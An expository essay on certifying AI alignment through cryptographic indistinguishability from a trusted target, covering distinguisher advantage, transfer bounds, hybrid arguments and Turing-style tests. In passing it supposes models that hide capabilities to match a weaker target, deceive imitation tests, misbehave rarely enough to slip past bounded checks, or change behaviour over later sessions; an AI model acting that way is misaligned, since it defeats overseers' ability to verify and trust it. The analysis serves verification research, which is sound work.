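# Indistinguishability from a target under bounded tests: what it does and does not certify about AI alignment

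## The distinguishing test and how its result is measured

Two sources of data are indistinguishable to an observer if, given output from one of them, the observer can tell which one produced it no better than by guessing, or only slightly better. Cryptographers formalized this idea in the early 1980s to define a secure cipher, and it is now also used to study random numbers, forecasts and language models. *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability* (Gopalan and Hu, 2025) traces the idea to the Turing test, in which a judge exchanges text with a hidden party and must decide whether that party is a human or a machine.

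In AI safety, indistinguishability suggests a way to check a model whose inner workings nobody can read reliably. The verifier, meaning whoever runs the tests and draws the conclusion, picks a target whose behaviour it already trusts, such as a group of careful professionals or an older model with a good record. If the verifier cannot tell the model from the target with any test it has the resources to run, then perhaps the model deserves some of the trust that the target has.

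The verifier wants to know whether the model is aligned, meaning that it is trying to do what the people responsible for it want and would keep trying in situations that nobody tested. Alignment therefore covers aims as well as conduct, while a distinguishing test examines only some of the model's conduct. How much the verifier can conclude depends heavily on what it means to say that a test "cannot tell apart" the model and its target, and cryptographers' definitions are very helpful here.

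### The guessing game

A referee secretly tosses a fair coin. The referee collects behaviour from the model if the coin lands heads and from the target if it lands tails, then passes it unlabelled to a discriminator, which cryptographers call a "distinguisher". The behaviour can be a single answer, a thousand answers, or the full log of a week's work by an AI agent. The discriminator reads it and outputs 1 for "model" or 0 for "target". Any procedure with that kind of output can serve as the discriminator, such as a large neural network, a person with a checklist, or a one-line script.

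Take the script. Suppose the model refuses 3% of requests and the target refuses 1%, and the script outputs 1 if the answer is a refusal and 0 otherwise. It then outputs 1 on 3% of the model's answers and on 1% of the target's. The gap between those two probabilities, 0.02, is the script's advantage. For any discriminator D:

advantage of D = | Pr[D outputs 1 on the model's behaviour] − Pr[D outputs 1 on the target's behaviour] |

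The absolute value is there because a reliably wrong discriminator becomes reliably right when its outputs are swapped, so it is just as useful.

The advantage fixes the chance of a correct guess. Write *a* for the probability that D outputs 1 on the model's behaviour and *b* for the probability that it outputs 1 on the target's, with *a* at least as large as *b*. On heads, D is right with probability *a*. On tails, it is right with probability 1 − *b*. Each side of the coin comes up half the time, so the chance of a correct guess is

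½·a + ½·(1 − b) = ½ + ½·(a − b),

which is one half plus half the advantage. The refusal script is right 51% of the time. Laur (2010), in *Computational Indistinguishability*, reaches the same quantity from the side of the errors, as 1 minus the sum of the two error rates. The script misses 97% of the model's answers and raises a false alarm on 1% of the target's, and 1 − 0.98 is again 0.02.

Accuracy alone is a poor measure because it depends on how often the answers come from the target. If nine in ten did, a discriminator that always output 0, meaning "target", would be right 90% of the time but have an advantage of zero.

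### The best possible discriminator

The script ignores everything except refusals. Suppose somebody sorts the answers a little more finely and finds this:

| Kind of answer | Model | Target | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | 3% | 1% | +2 |
| Clarifying question | 17% | 9% | +8 |
| Direct answer | 80% | 90% | −10 |

A discriminator that outputs 1 on refusals and clarifying questions has an advantage of 0.20 − 0.10 = 0.10, five times the script's. No discriminator that uses only these three categories can do better, because adding a category to the "output 1" list changes the gap by the difference in the last column, and the best list therefore contains only the categories with a plus sign, and all of them.

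The same reasoning works if each possible text is its own category, and it leads to the total variation distance:

total variation distance = ½ · Σ | Pr[model produces x] − Pr[target produces x] |, summed over every possible behaviour x.

In the table, the total variation distance is half of 2 + 8 + 10, or 10 points. Laur uses the Neyman–Pearson theorem, a classical result on optimal statistical tests, to show that this distance equals the largest advantage any discriminator could have, even with unlimited computing power. Using finer categories can raise this distance but never lower it, so two sources that differ by 10 points in the table might differ by 60 if the categories also took wording into account.

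For language models, this theoretical ceiling can be estimated in practice. *Total Variation Distance Estimation in Autoregressive Models* (Price, Tian and colleagues, 2026) estimates the distance to check whether two services that claim to run the same model produce the same text. The paper tests this on two software engines serving identical weights of a small Qwen model. If both sources reveal their next-token probabilities (the probability each assigns to every possible next word or word fragment), the number of queries needed grows only in proportion to the length of the text. A verifier whose target is another model may therefore be able to estimate the total variation distance directly, at least for the prompts it uses. This method does not work when the target is a group of people, because they cannot supply next-token probabilities.

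### Perfect, statistical and computational indistinguishability

If the total variation distance is exactly zero, the model and the target produce every behaviour with the same probability, and every discriminator is right half the time. This is perfect indistinguishability. Statistical indistinguishability allows a tiny distance above zero. *Mathematical Foundations of Modern Cryptography* (Goldwasser, 2002) gives the example of random *k*-bit strings with half the probability of the all-zeros string moved to the all-ones string. For *k* = 100, the distance from true randomness is about 4 × 10⁻³¹, and no algorithm, however powerful, will detect the difference from any realistic number of samples.

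Computational indistinguishability requires only that discriminators within a set computational limit have very small advantage. It puts no limit on the total variation distance, so two sources can be computationally indistinguishable yet statistically far apart. Goldwasser reports that such pairs, where both sources can be run efficiently, exist if and only if there are one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to invert. Nobody has proved that one-way functions exist, but most of modern cryptography depends on their existence.

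Cryptographers settle for this weaker grade mostly because the stronger ones require too much. Claude Shannon had shown in the 1940s that perfect secrecy requires the two parties to share in advance a secret as large as the total information content of everything they will later send. Public-key encryption, which lets strangers communicate securely, is impossible against an eavesdropper with unlimited computing power. Goldwasser and Micali (1984), in *Probabilistic Encryption*, therefore considered only eavesdroppers with feasible resources. Their "line-tapper" is a circuit that reads an encrypted message and outputs a single bit. They compare the probability that it outputs 1 on encryptions of one message with the probability that it does so on encryptions of another, and the gap between the two is the advantage. By their definition, a cipher is secure if no eavesdropper of feasible size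 can find two messages for which the gap is noticeable. They describe the result as a polynomially bounded version of Shannon's perfect secrecy.

Andrew Yao applied the idea to random numbers in 1982. By Yao's standard, a generator is good enough if no efficient procedure can tell its output from coin tosses. *On the Impact of Cryptography on Complexity Theory* (Goldreich, 2019) recounts Yao's observation that this is equivalent to requiring that no efficient procedure, given the bits so far, can predict the next one noticeably better than chance.

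Goldreich also illustrates the change with a thought experiment. Alice tosses a coin, and Bob has to call it while it is in the air. The coin's motion already determines the outcome, but with his eyes alone Bob is right half the time. If he had precise recording equipment and a computer that could solve the equations of motion fast enough, he might do much better. The coin is the same in both cases, so whether it counts as random depends on the observer's information and computing power. Indistinguishability from a target depends on the observer in the same way.

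### Stating the limits in numbers

Textbook definitions of computational indistinguishability are asymptotic. They concern an infinite family of sources, indexed by a number *k* such as the length of a key, and require the advantage of every efficient discriminator to be negligible, which means that it eventually shrinks faster than every inverse power of *k*, such as 1/*k* or 1/*k*². This requirement doesn't limit the advantage at any particular *k*. Goldwasser points out that an asymptotic definition of a one-way function likewise leaves open whether somebody can easily break the function on 512-bit inputs, and that definitions in this style need adapting before they apply directly in practice.

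The problem is worse for a verifier, who has a single finished model with one set of weights and therefore no *k*. An asymptotic guarantee is compatible with any advantage on that model.

Another approach is to state the bounds as explicit numbers. *A Concrete Security Treatment of Symmetric Encryption* (Bellare, Desai and colleagues, 2000) did this for ciphers, giving explicit bounds on an attacker's success and attacks that match them. Laur calls two distributions (*t*, ε)-indistinguishable if no algorithm running for at most *t* steps has an advantage above ε. The lecture notes for *CSI 5138* (2023), a University of Ottawa course on computational complexity, limit the size of the circuit instead. Size and time are separate limits because a huge lookup table can answer instantly, while a ten-line program can run for a year.

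For example, a test of an AI model might limit discriminators to ten billion parameters, one hour of computing time, and 1,000 answers to prompts drawn from last month's customer traffic, with no access to the weights or the next-token probabilities. These limits define the discriminator class. If no discriminator in it has an advantage above 0.05, the model is ε-indistinguishable from the target for that class, with ε = 0.05.

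Leave out the number of samples and the claim becomes nearly worthless. On a single answer, the refusal script has an advantage of 0.02, comfortably below 0.05. Over 1,000 independent answers, though, the model refuses about 30 times and the target about 10 times. A script that counts refusals and outputs 1 at twenty or more has an advantage above 0.95. (How many samples a verifier needs for smaller differences is a subject of its own.)

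The discriminator's access matters as much. It might get only transcripts that somebody else collected, or it might ask its own questions. *Pseudorandom functions*, keyed functions meant to pass for purely random ones, must meet the more demanding requirement. *How to Construct Random Functions* lets the discriminator ask for the function's value at any inputs it chooses, and compares this setup to the Turing test. Laur's version also limits the number of questions, *q*. For language models, Cao and Vempala (2025) use a narrower test in *Provable Long-Range Benefits of Next-Token Prediction*. Their discriminator reads the opening of a genuine document, which it does not choose, followed by the next *k* tokens from either the same document or the model.

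The right class of discriminators depends on the application. Goldreich notes that cryptographers usually allow the discriminator more resources than the generator, since attackers may be willing to use more than honest users. In other applications, such as removing the randomness from an algorithm, the generator may use far more than the discriminator. A verifier who checks a frontier model with a smaller trusted one also has fewer resources than the system being tested, so intuitions from cryptography can mislead there.

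### One failed discriminator and a whole class

Cao and Vempala call two sources ε-indistinguishable "by" a particular discriminator if its advantage is at most ε. They call them ε-indistinguishable "to" discriminators of a given size if no discriminator of that size has an advantage greater than ε. The second claim is much stronger. A single discriminator of that size with an advantage above ε refutes it, but even a hundred that fail don't prove it, because another may succeed.

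Most evidence about AI models shows that a particular discriminator failed to tell the model from the target. Cao and Vempala observe that the scoring functions in ordinary evaluations, for correctness, factuality or coherence, are themselves discriminators. If the model and the target both pass 90% of the items on a coding benchmark, the verifier learns from the score only that "passed the item" is a discriminator with an advantage of zero.

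For decades people judged random number generators by batteries of statistical tests, but Goldreich warns that a generator that passes some of these tests may still fail a new one. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes a well-known battery of 15. Rukhin, Soto and colleagues (2010), who describe the battery, acknowledge that "no set of statistical tests can absolutely certify a generator" for a particular use. In *NIST SP 800-22 and GM/T 0005-2012 Tests*, Saarinen examined the example generators in their document and found insecure ones that pass. One of them works by repeated cubing, and a certain byte of its output always recurs exactly 1,024 bytes later. The battery does not detect this repetition. A discriminator that compares those two bytes and outputs 1 if they match would always output 1 on the generator and would output 1 with probability 1/256 on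 random data, so its advantage is about 0.996 from a single comparison. This discriminator is also far simpler than several of the 15 tests that missed the repetition.

Nobody can run every discriminator in a large class, so a claim about the whole class has to come from an argument. Goldwasser and Micali proved that anyone with a successful line-tapper could convert it into a method for solving a particular problem in number theory. If that problem is intractable, as mathematicians believe, then no feasible line-tapper can succeed, including those nobody has thought of. The proof was possible because they had designed the cipher around the problem. Developers train language models without building them around a hard problem, so the verifier usually has to infer the claim about the class from the discriminators it has tried.

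Still, the claim about the class is the one worth having as evidence about alignment. If it is true, the verifier can conclude that any property of behaviour that some discriminator in the class can check has the same probability under the model as under the target, to within ε.

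## What carries over from the target when no discriminator succeeds

We assume from here on that the claim about the whole class is true. Checkable properties then carry over from the target to the model, to within ε. This result is the transfer bound. Its proof takes a few lines, and most of what a verifier can conclude from indistinguishability follows from it.

### The transfer bound

Take a property such as "the answer recommends more than the maximum safe dose". Imagine a program, the checker, that reads an answer and outputs 1 if the answer has the property and 0 if it doesn't. If the checker stays within the limits of the class, it is itself one of the discriminators in the class, and its advantage is

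| Pr[the model's answer has the property] − Pr[the target's answer has the property] |.

No discriminator in the class has an advantage above ε, so these two probabilities differ by at most ε. That is the whole proof.

A property carries over from the target if a small enough checker for it exists, even if nobody has written the checker or thought of the property. Goldreich (2008), in *Pseudorandom Generators*, gives this as the strength of defining pseudorandomness by indistinguishability, since the definition covers every efficient application.

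Now some numbers. Suppose ε = 0.001 and the target breaks a certain rule once in 10,000 answers. The model's probability of breaking it can then be as high as 0.0001 + 0.001 = 0.0011, or 11 times in 10,000. The same ε is a tight limit on common behaviour and a loose one on rare behaviour:

| How often the target breaks the rule | Most often the model can break it | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 in 10,000 | 1,010 in 10,000 | 1.01 |
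| 100 in 10,000 | 110 in 10,000 | 1.1 |
| 10 in 10,000 | 20 in 10,000 | 2 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 11 in 10,000 | 11 |
| Never | 10 in 10,000 | no limit |

Suppose the target breaks a rule about once in 10,000 answers, and a model copies the target exactly in 999 answers out of 1,000 and breaks the rule in the remaining one. The model's total variation distance from the target is at most 0.001, so even a discriminator with unlimited computing power could not achieve an advantage above 0.001. But the model breaks the rule about 11 times in 10,000, which is about the highest rate that distance allows. The verifier can only rule this model out by establishing a smaller ε.

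The bound applies to the checker's verdicts, which can be wrong. If the checker is wrong on a fraction η of the target's answers and η′ of the model's, the true probabilities can differ by as much as ε + η + η′. The verifier can estimate η by having experts review a sample of the target's answers, but η′ might be much larger, for instance if the model writes answers that happen to fool the checker. This is mostly not a problem if a slower, more reliable checker also fits within the class, because disagreement between the two checkers is then a checkable property too, and its probability differs by at most ε between the model and the target.

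The bound also applies to an average over prompts, so differences on some prompts can cancel differences on others. Suppose half the prompts are about medicine and half about chemistry. The target gives dangerous advice on 2% of each, while the model gives it on 4% of the chemistry prompts and never on the medical ones. The overall rate is 2% for both, so a checker for dangerous advice has an advantage of zero. A discriminator that reverses the checker's output on medical prompts makes the two differences add, which gives it an advantage of 0.02. Goldreich uses the same technique in a proof about pseudorandom generators. It works whenever the discriminator can tell which way the two sources differ on each prompt. If the class includes such discriminators, ε also limits the average size of the gap on individual prompts.

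### Average harm

Harm comes in degrees, so a verifier may prefer to give each transcript a score *h* between 0 (harmless) and 1 (the worst possible). The transfer bound also applies to the average score. Consider a discriminator that computes *h* and then outputs 1 with probability *h*. Its overall probability of outputting 1 is the average of *h*, so its advantage is the difference between the model's average harm and the target's. If the scorer is efficient enough to fit within the class, that difference is at most ε.

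If harm runs from 0 to some other maximum *B*, dividing every score by *B* shows that the model's average harm exceeds the target's by at most *B*·ε. For example, if a customer-service model can cost a company at most $100 per conversation and ε = 0.001, its average cost per conversation exceeds the target's by at most 10 cents. For an agent that could lose $50 million in a single run, the same calculation gives a limit of $50,000 per run, which is too high to be reassuring.

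If losses have no maximum, a small discriminator advantage does not limit how much the average loss can rise. Suppose a model copies the target in 999 runs out of 1,000 and causes a loss of *L* in the remaining run. The average loss rises by about *L*/1,000, however large *L* is, while every discriminator's advantage stays at or below 0.001.

Price and colleagues prefer total variation distance to the more commonly used Kullback–Leibler divergence for comparing two language models. The Kullback–Leibler divergence averages the logarithm of the ratio between the two models' probabilities, so it becomes infinite if the first model sometimes produces a text that the second never would. They consider this a drawback because a harmless filter on swear words is enough to cause it. It is less obviously a drawback for a verifier worried about catastrophes, because a single text that the target would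 never produce may cause one.

### What users can do with the answers

People usually do something with a model's answer, such as pasting it into a program, combining it with other documents, or acting on it over several steps. The transfer bound covers these uses too, because everything the user does with the answer, plus a final check on whether the user succeeded, can be treated as one procedure. If the whole procedure fits within the class, it is a discriminator, so the user's chance of success differs by at most ε between the model and the target. The user's work counts against the class's limits. If the class allows one hour of computing and the user's workflow takes 50 minutes, only ten minutes are left for checking the result.

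Goldreich proves a version of this for randomized algorithms that get their coin tosses from a pseudorandom generator instead of true randomness. In the proof, a "finder" searches for inputs on which the substitution changes the algorithm's behaviour, and a "tester" examines the output. No efficient finder and tester can expose more than a negligible difference. The proof is the same whether the finder is an ordinary customer or an attacker.

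This argument is also behind zero-knowledge proofs, which convince somebody that a statement is true while revealing nothing else. Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff (1989), in *The Knowledge Complexity of Interactive Proof Systems*, introduced them and gave an example from number theory. A prover wants to convince a recipient that *y* is a square modulo a large number *x*, meaning that some whole number's square leaves the same remainder as *y* on division by *x*. The prover doesn't want to reveal that square root. They repeat the following round many times:

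1. The prover sends a random square, *u*.
2. The recipient tosses a coin.
3. On heads, the prover reveals a square root of *u*. On tails, the prover reveals a square root of *u*·*y*.

If *y* is not a square, then *u* and *u*·*y* cannot both be squares, so a cheating prover fails each round with probability at least one half. The chance that it passes 20 rounds is less than one in a million.

An honest prover reveals nothing to the recipient except that *y* is a square, because the recipient could have written the same conversation alone by working backwards. The recipient would toss the coin, choose a random number *v*, then set *u* to *v*² on heads or to *v*² divided by *y* on tails (all modulo *x*). The forged conversation has exactly the same distribution as a real one, and forging it doesn't require a square root of *y*. Anything the recipient can compute from the real conversation can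 therefore also be computed from the forgery. Goldwasser and colleagues require this to hold even for recipients who break the rules of the protocol to extract more. Their general definition requires only that the two distributions be computationally indistinguishable, not identical.

Suppose that amateurs who can question a panel of trusted chemists then pass a written exam on making a toxin 2% of the time. If the model is indistinguishable from the panel with ε = 0.001, and the class of discriminators is large enough to include the amateurs' questions, their reasoning and the marking of the exam, then amateurs who question the model instead pass at most 2.1% of the time. The model therefore gives them almost no more help on the exam than the panel does. The same limit of 0.1 percentage points on the increase applies to every questioning strategy that fits within the class.

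Goldwasser and colleagues give a cheating recipient an extra input, which may hold prior knowledge or a record of earlier conversations, and they let discriminators have information built in for a similar reason. Without the extra input, they could not prove that a zero-knowledge protocol stays zero-knowledge when repeated. A verifier should likewise give discriminators the knowledge that real users may have. If some users have leaked documents, or know a phrase that sets off unusual behaviour, a class of discriminators without that knowledge doesn't represent them.

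The rest of the system must also fit within the class of discriminators. Goldwasser and colleagues wanted a zero-knowledge proof to safely replace a trusted party within a larger protocol. They could prove this in particular cases, but wrote that a general theorem would first need a general framework for discussing protocols. If a model replaces a human reviewer in a team of a thousand powerful AI agents, those agents use its answers, and a class limited to an hour of computing almost certainly doesn't include them.

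### Repeated use

So far the discriminator has read a single transcript. Deployed models produce millions, and small differences add up. The hybrid argument limits how fast these differences add up. *Characterizing the Distinguishability of Product Distributions through Multicalibration* (Marcussen, Putterman and Vadhan, 2024) traces the argument to Goldwasser and Micali's 1984 paper.

Suppose a discriminator D reads three independent transcripts, all from the model or all from the target, and has an advantage of δ. Write M for a model transcript and T for a target transcript, and line up four sequences:

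TTT, MTT, MMT, MMM.

Each sequence differs from its neighbour in one position. Between TTT and MMM, the probability that D outputs 1 changes by δ in total, so it changes by δ/3 per step on average. We can therefore build a discriminator that needs only one transcript. It picks one of the three steps at random, puts the transcript it received in the position that changes at that step, fills the other two positions with transcripts it generates itself, and runs D on the result. Its advantage is δ/3. As Goldreich remarks, "an algorithm is an algorithm", so D can be run on any input, including mixed sequences such as MTT that it wasn't designed to read.

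Since no single-transcript discriminator in the class has an advantage above ε, δ can be at most 3ε. For *m* transcripts the limit is *m*·ε. With ε = 0.001, this gives 0.1 for 100 transcripts and 1 for 1,000. An advantage can never exceed 1, so at 1,000 transcripts the limit guarantees nothing. This loss hardly matters in cryptography. If ε is 2⁻¹⁰⁰, the limit is still below 10⁻²¹ for a billion transcripts. A verifier who gets ε from a statistical test will never have a value as small as 2⁻¹⁰⁰.

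Geier (2021), in *A Tight Computational Indistinguishability Bound for Product Distributions*, proves a somewhat better limit. Advantages combine like the probabilities of independent events, so two transcripts give ε + ε − ε² instead of 2ε. For *m* transcripts the limit is 1 − (1 − ε)^*m*, which is about 0.63 for 1,000 transcripts at ε = 0.001. A discriminator could then guess correctly about 82% of the time. The improved limit only covers discriminators somewhat smaller than those in the original class.

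The model that misbehaves once in 1,000 answers shows why the general limit can't be much lower. If the target never misbehaves that way, a single occurrence distinguishes the model from the target, and the chance of at least one occurrence in 1,000 answers is 63%. Other differences take many more samples to detect. Marcussen and colleagues compare a fair coin with one that lands heads with probability ½ + ε. For ε = 0.001, telling them apart reliably takes on the order of a million tosses rather than a thousand.

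All of this applies to conclusions about the whole collection of transcripts, such as "no rule was broken all month". The limit on the average rate of violations doesn't weaken as the number of answers grows. If the target breaks a rule once in 10,000 answers, it will break it about 100 times in a million, and the model will break it at most about 1,100 times on average, as the single-answer bound implies.

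The hybrid argument requires the new discriminator to generate transcripts from both sources. It can do this quickly for a model but not for a panel of surgeons. Without efficient sampling, the conclusion can fail. Goldreich and Sudan (1998), in *Computational Indistinguishability: A Sample Hierarchy*, prove that for any reasonable number *k* there are two sources that no efficient algorithm can tell apart from *k* samples, but that an efficient algorithm can tell apart from *k* + 1. For *k* = 1, one source produces random points and the other produces points on a secret line whose value at zero lies in an agreed half of the possible range. A single point from the line looks random, but two points determine the line, so an algorithm can easily check its value at zero.

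The paper also describes a way around the condition. Discriminators that are circuits with built-in information can store samples instead of generating them. If the target is a group of people, the verifier should therefore include discriminators that contain an archive of those people's past work.

The transcripts must also be independent. If an agent remembers earlier sessions and changes its behaviour after the five-hundredth, a test of its first session doesn't limit how it behaves later. The verifier would have to establish a value of ε for the whole history, treated as one long transcript.

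### Narrowing to one kind of case

Verifiers often care about one kind of situation, for example what an agent does after it has obtained administrator rights by accident. Let *q* be the probability of that event under the target and *q*′ its probability under the model. Let *a* and *a*′ be the probabilities that the event happens and the agent also reports it. The reporting rates, given the event, are *a*/*q* and *a*′/*q*′, and a little algebra gives

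a′/q′ − a/q = (a′ − a)/q + (a′/q′) · (q − q′)/q.

Both "the event happened" and "the event happened and the agent reported it" are checkable, so *a*′ differs from *a*, and *q*′ from *q*, by at most ε. Since *a*′/*q*′ is at most 1, each of the two terms on the right is at most ε/*q* in size, and the gap between the reporting rates is at most 2ε/*q*.

Dividing by a small *q* makes the limit loose. If the event happens in one run out of 100 and ε = 0.001, the gap can be as large as 0.2, so if the target reports 95% of these events, we can only guarantee that the model reports at least 75%. If the event happens in one run out of 500, we can guarantee nothing. The limit is tighter when the event depends only on the prompt, such as a question about explosives. Model and target receive the same prompts, so *q* and *q*′ are equal, the last term disappears, and the limit is ε/*q*.

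Gopalan and Hu describe the same problem in medical forecasting. A program's risk estimates may be accurate on average over all patients but wrong for those with an unusual medical history, who are too few to affect the average much. Multicalibration is a stricter standard that requires accurate estimates within each of a large collection of groups. Dwork, Kim and colleagues (2020), in *Outcome Indistinguishability*, prove that it is essentially equivalent to an indistinguishability requirement. The discriminator sees a patient's record, the program's estimate and an outcome, and must decide whether the outcome really happened or was drawn at random using the estimated probability. For AI models, the practical remedy is to test the important situation separately, using only prompts that lead to it, and establish a value of ε for that test alone.

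### What does not carry over

A guarantee that the target never does something does not carry over to the model. If the target never leaks a password, a model that is indistinguishable from it at ε = 0.001 may still leak one in every 1,000 transcripts. In program verification, a safety property is a requirement that something bad never happens. *Safety Is Π₁, Provability Is Σ₁* (2026) writes this as a statement about every input and every number of steps (Π₁ is the logicians' label for such "for every" statements). Each test settles one instance, and no finite list of passed tests covers every input. The transfer bound also covers properties that nobody tested, but it yields only probabilities, and only for the distribution from which the test prompts were drawn.

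Some properties can be checked only with more access than the discriminators had. For example, a discriminator that sees only unrelated transcripts can't tell whether a model would have given different medical advice to a patient with a different name. Dwork and colleagues distinguish four levels of access for a medical board auditing a program that predicts survival. The board may see only patient records and outcomes, or see the predictions too, or ask for predictions about patients it chooses, or read the program's code. They show that, under plausible assumptions, the last two levels are much harder for a program to satisfy. They regard this as scientific support for letting auditors query such programs instead of giving them only past predictions.

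Other properties are impractical to check. A pension adviser's clients find out after 30 years whether the advice was good, and a scorer with an hour of computing time can't calculate that from the transcript. It can check whether the advice is diversified, cites real products and resembles what good advisers write. Those features carry over from the target, but the outcome may not unless they determine it. The same is true of research plans, legislation and large pieces of software, whose most important consequences may depend on the rest of the world and take years to appear.

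Finally, someone with more computing power than the verifier may find harm that every discriminator in the class missed. Suppose the target's code contains an exploitable flaw 1% of the time and the model's code 30% of the time, but finding the flaw takes a month on a large cluster. Discriminators limited to an hour may not be able to tell the two apart, but an attacker who can run the cluster for a month can find the flaws. Secure encryption is a more extreme example. Without the key, a discriminator with bounded computing power can't distinguish encrypted zeros from encrypted ones, even though the property "this message decrypts to 1" has probability 0 for the zeros and 1 for the ones. Anyone with the key, or enough computing power to do without it, can tell them apart.

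## Which target would make indistinguishability evidence of alignment

The transfer bound applies to a target's faults as well as its virtues. If trusted advisers flatter their clients in 5% of conversations, a model that is indistinguishable from them does so in about 5% too, and the same holds for checkable faults that nobody has noticed yet. To conclude anything about the model's alignment, a verifier therefore needs a reason to think the target is aligned that doesn't come from comparing the two.

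### Candidate targets

The obvious target is people who already do the model's job. The verifier can sample their behaviour, though slowly and at professional rates. Internet text is a cheaper sample of human behaviour, but a far less selective one. The reasons for trusting the professionals come from outside the test, such as their training and what they stand to lose by misconduct.

A group of people can still make a strange target for a single model. Suppose a bank compares a model with its 200 loan officers, one of whom accepts every bribe while the others accept none. If the verifier picks an officer at random for each case, the records show an accepted bribe in one out of 200 attempts, and a model that accepts at random at that rate matches them exactly. The bank can dismiss the dishonest officer and keep the rest, but it can't separate the model's dishonest behavior from the rest of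 the model in the same way. A discriminator that reads many cases handled by the same officer could see the difference, because each officer either always or never accepts bribes, while the model occasionally does. The verifier should therefore compare long work histories where it can get them.

Even long histories only record what people did with a loan officer's powers. They don't show what the same people would do if they could access every account at the bank and work on a thousand cases at once, as the bank may plan to let the model do. For tasks beyond human ability, there are no human samples.

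A panel that follows a written specification is slower still, but its members can look things up and correct one another. Its faults come from the specification and how its members interpret it. Disagreement is also a problem. *Moral disagreement and the limits of AI value alignment* describes MedEthEx, an early program that learned from a medical ethicist's judgements on cases such as a patient refusing treatment. MedEthEx needs one answer per case, so it can't learn from two ethicists who disagree, and at best it approximates the person who trained it.

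A panel can serve as the target even if its members disagree. If they split 60–40 on whether to accept a patient's refusal, and the verifier samples one member at a time, an indistinguishable model must give each answer about as often as the panel does, so two patients with identical cases may get different advice by chance. A model that always sides with the majority would treat them alike, but a discriminator that reads its recommendations would have an advantage of 0.4. The verifier can avoid this by having the panel vote and using only its verdicts as the target. With good tools and plenty of time, a panel can handle harder tasks than its members could alone, but the target is still limited to the panel's own best work.

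An earlier trusted model is much easier to sample. The verifier can run it on any prompt, as often as needed, and can read its next-token probabilities. It is an excellent target when the developer wants nothing to change, for instance after compressing a model to run on cheaper chips. It is less useful for approving a more capable successor, which will differ from it on the very tasks the successor was meant to improve. The earlier model may exceed human ability on some tasks, but the developer needs separate grounds for trusting its work there. Its good record may also partly reflect its limits, since a model that never broke out of its test environment may have been unable to. The successor inherits any undiscovered faults, and small differences can build up over generations. If each generation is within 0.01 of the one before, the tenth successor may be as far as 0.1 from the original.

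The last candidate is an idealised adviser, a perfectly informed and well-meaning person who has reflected without limit. By definition it has no faults to pass on, and it covers every task, but nobody can sample its recommendations. Cryptographers also compare real systems with ideal ones, such as a random function whose table of values would be far too large to store. A referee can imitate that function perfectly by tossing fresh coins for each new question and remembering the answers, but nobody knows a comparable procedure for the ideal adviser.

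We know a few things about what such an adviser would do. For example, it would never give a stranger a working recipe for nerve gas. A checker that outputs 1 when an answer contains such a recipe would never output 1 on the adviser's answers, so its advantage is the rate at which the model gives out these recipes. The verifier can estimate that rate without samples from the adviser.

### Why a better model fails the test

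The idea of judging a machine by comparing it with people goes back to Turing's *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950). In the imitation game, an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a man and a woman and has to work out which is which. The man tries to mislead the interrogator, while the woman tries to help. A machine then takes the man's place, and Turing proposes replacing the question "Can machines think?" with "Does the interrogator guess wrong as often as before?"

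*The Turing Test*, in the *Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science*, lists three explanations of why Turing replaced the question "Can machines think?" with the imitation game. On the behaviourist view, thinking is just behaving as if one thinks. A standard counterexample is a giant lookup table that gives all the right answers. On the response-dependence view, a machine thinks if people playing the game respond to it as if it thinks. On the inductive view, success is evidence that the machine imitates or duplicates the relevant features of a thinking brain. Only the inductive view is much use to a verifier, because alignment includes aims as well as conduct, and people's trust in a model doesn't make it trustworthy.

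Turing saw that a machine could fail the imitation game by being too fast and accurate at arithmetic, and suggested programming it to make deliberate mistakes. Turing also conceded that a machine might fail because it did something worth calling thinking that was very different from what a person does. Turing could tolerate such failures because a pass would still be impressive. They are a worse problem for a verifier, because a developer who trains a model to be indistinguishable from a less capable target is training it to hide what it can do.

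A model that is safer than the target can also fail an indistinguishability test. Suppose the target breaks a rule in 1% of its answers and the model never does. Over 1,000 answers the target almost certainly breaks the rule at least once, so a discriminator that outputs 1 when it finds no violation has an advantage above 0.999. Indistinguishability is therefore not necessary for alignment, and with a flawed target it is not sufficient either.

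A machine can pass a Turing test and still be easy to distinguish from a person. In Jones and Bergen's *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025), participants held five-minute conversations with a person and a machine at the same time, then picked which one was human. They picked GPT-4.5, which had instructions to adopt a humanlike persona, 73% of the time. That is a pass by the usual standard, but anyone who reversed the participants' verdicts would have identified the machine 73% of the time, an advantage of 0.46. LLaMa-3.1-405B, with the same instructions, was much closer to indistinguishable. Participants picked it 56% of the time, which did not differ significantly from chance. They picked GPT-4o without the persona 21% of the time, slightly less than ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s, at 23%. Few people would rank the four systems for usefulness or safety in the order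 of these percentages.

A verifier can allow for better models by testing in one direction only. For a checker that detects something bad, it drops the absolute value from the definition of advantage and requires

Pr[checker outputs 1 on the model's behaviour] − Pr[checker outputs 1 on the target's behaviour] ≤ ε.

Under the one-sided requirement, a model that breaks the rule less often than the target passes. But the verifier has to decide in advance which outcomes are bad. It can't apply the requirement to every discriminator in the class, because if the class also contains each discriminator's reverse, the requirement becomes two-sided again. So the verifier must choose a collection of harm checkers, and the guarantee no longer covers harms outside that collection.

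### The moral Turing test

Colin Allen, Gary Varner and Jason Zinser proposed a moral version of Turing's game in 2000. The interrogator talks with a person and a machine about morality, and the machine passes if the interrogator can't identify it better than chance. Because a machine might stand out by behaving consistently better than people, they also suggested a "comparative" version, a one-sided test in which a human judge decides whether one of the two is less moral. The machine passes if the judge doesn't rank it below the human.

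Arnold and Scheutz argued in 2016 that imitation is the wrong basis for such a test. A machine could pass by deception or with inadequate reasoning. It could also match people while doing less good than it is capable of. If a human crew would save six people, a rescue robot that could save ten would pass by saving six. They preferred to verify a system's reasoning directly, which requires designers to build the system transparently. Thomas and Hussain (2023), in *Moral Attribution in Moral Turing Test*, make a related objection that the test measures how well a machine talks about morality rather than what it does.

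The complaint about talk is the easiest to answer. Allen and colleagues had already suggested giving judges descriptions of real actions, with anything that would identify the agent removed, and AI agents now leave detailed logs of their actions. Bohn (2024), in *The Moral Turing Test*, defends the test as a good *sufficiency* test for acting morally. On that reading, failing proves nothing, so it doesn't matter that a morally better machine might fail. Diane Proudfoot criticised this defence, and Bohn replied in *In Defense of the Moral Turing Test* (2025). Deception remains a serious problem for drawing conclusions about aims. Direct verification would be better, but developers don't build large language models with reasoning that an outsider can check line by line.

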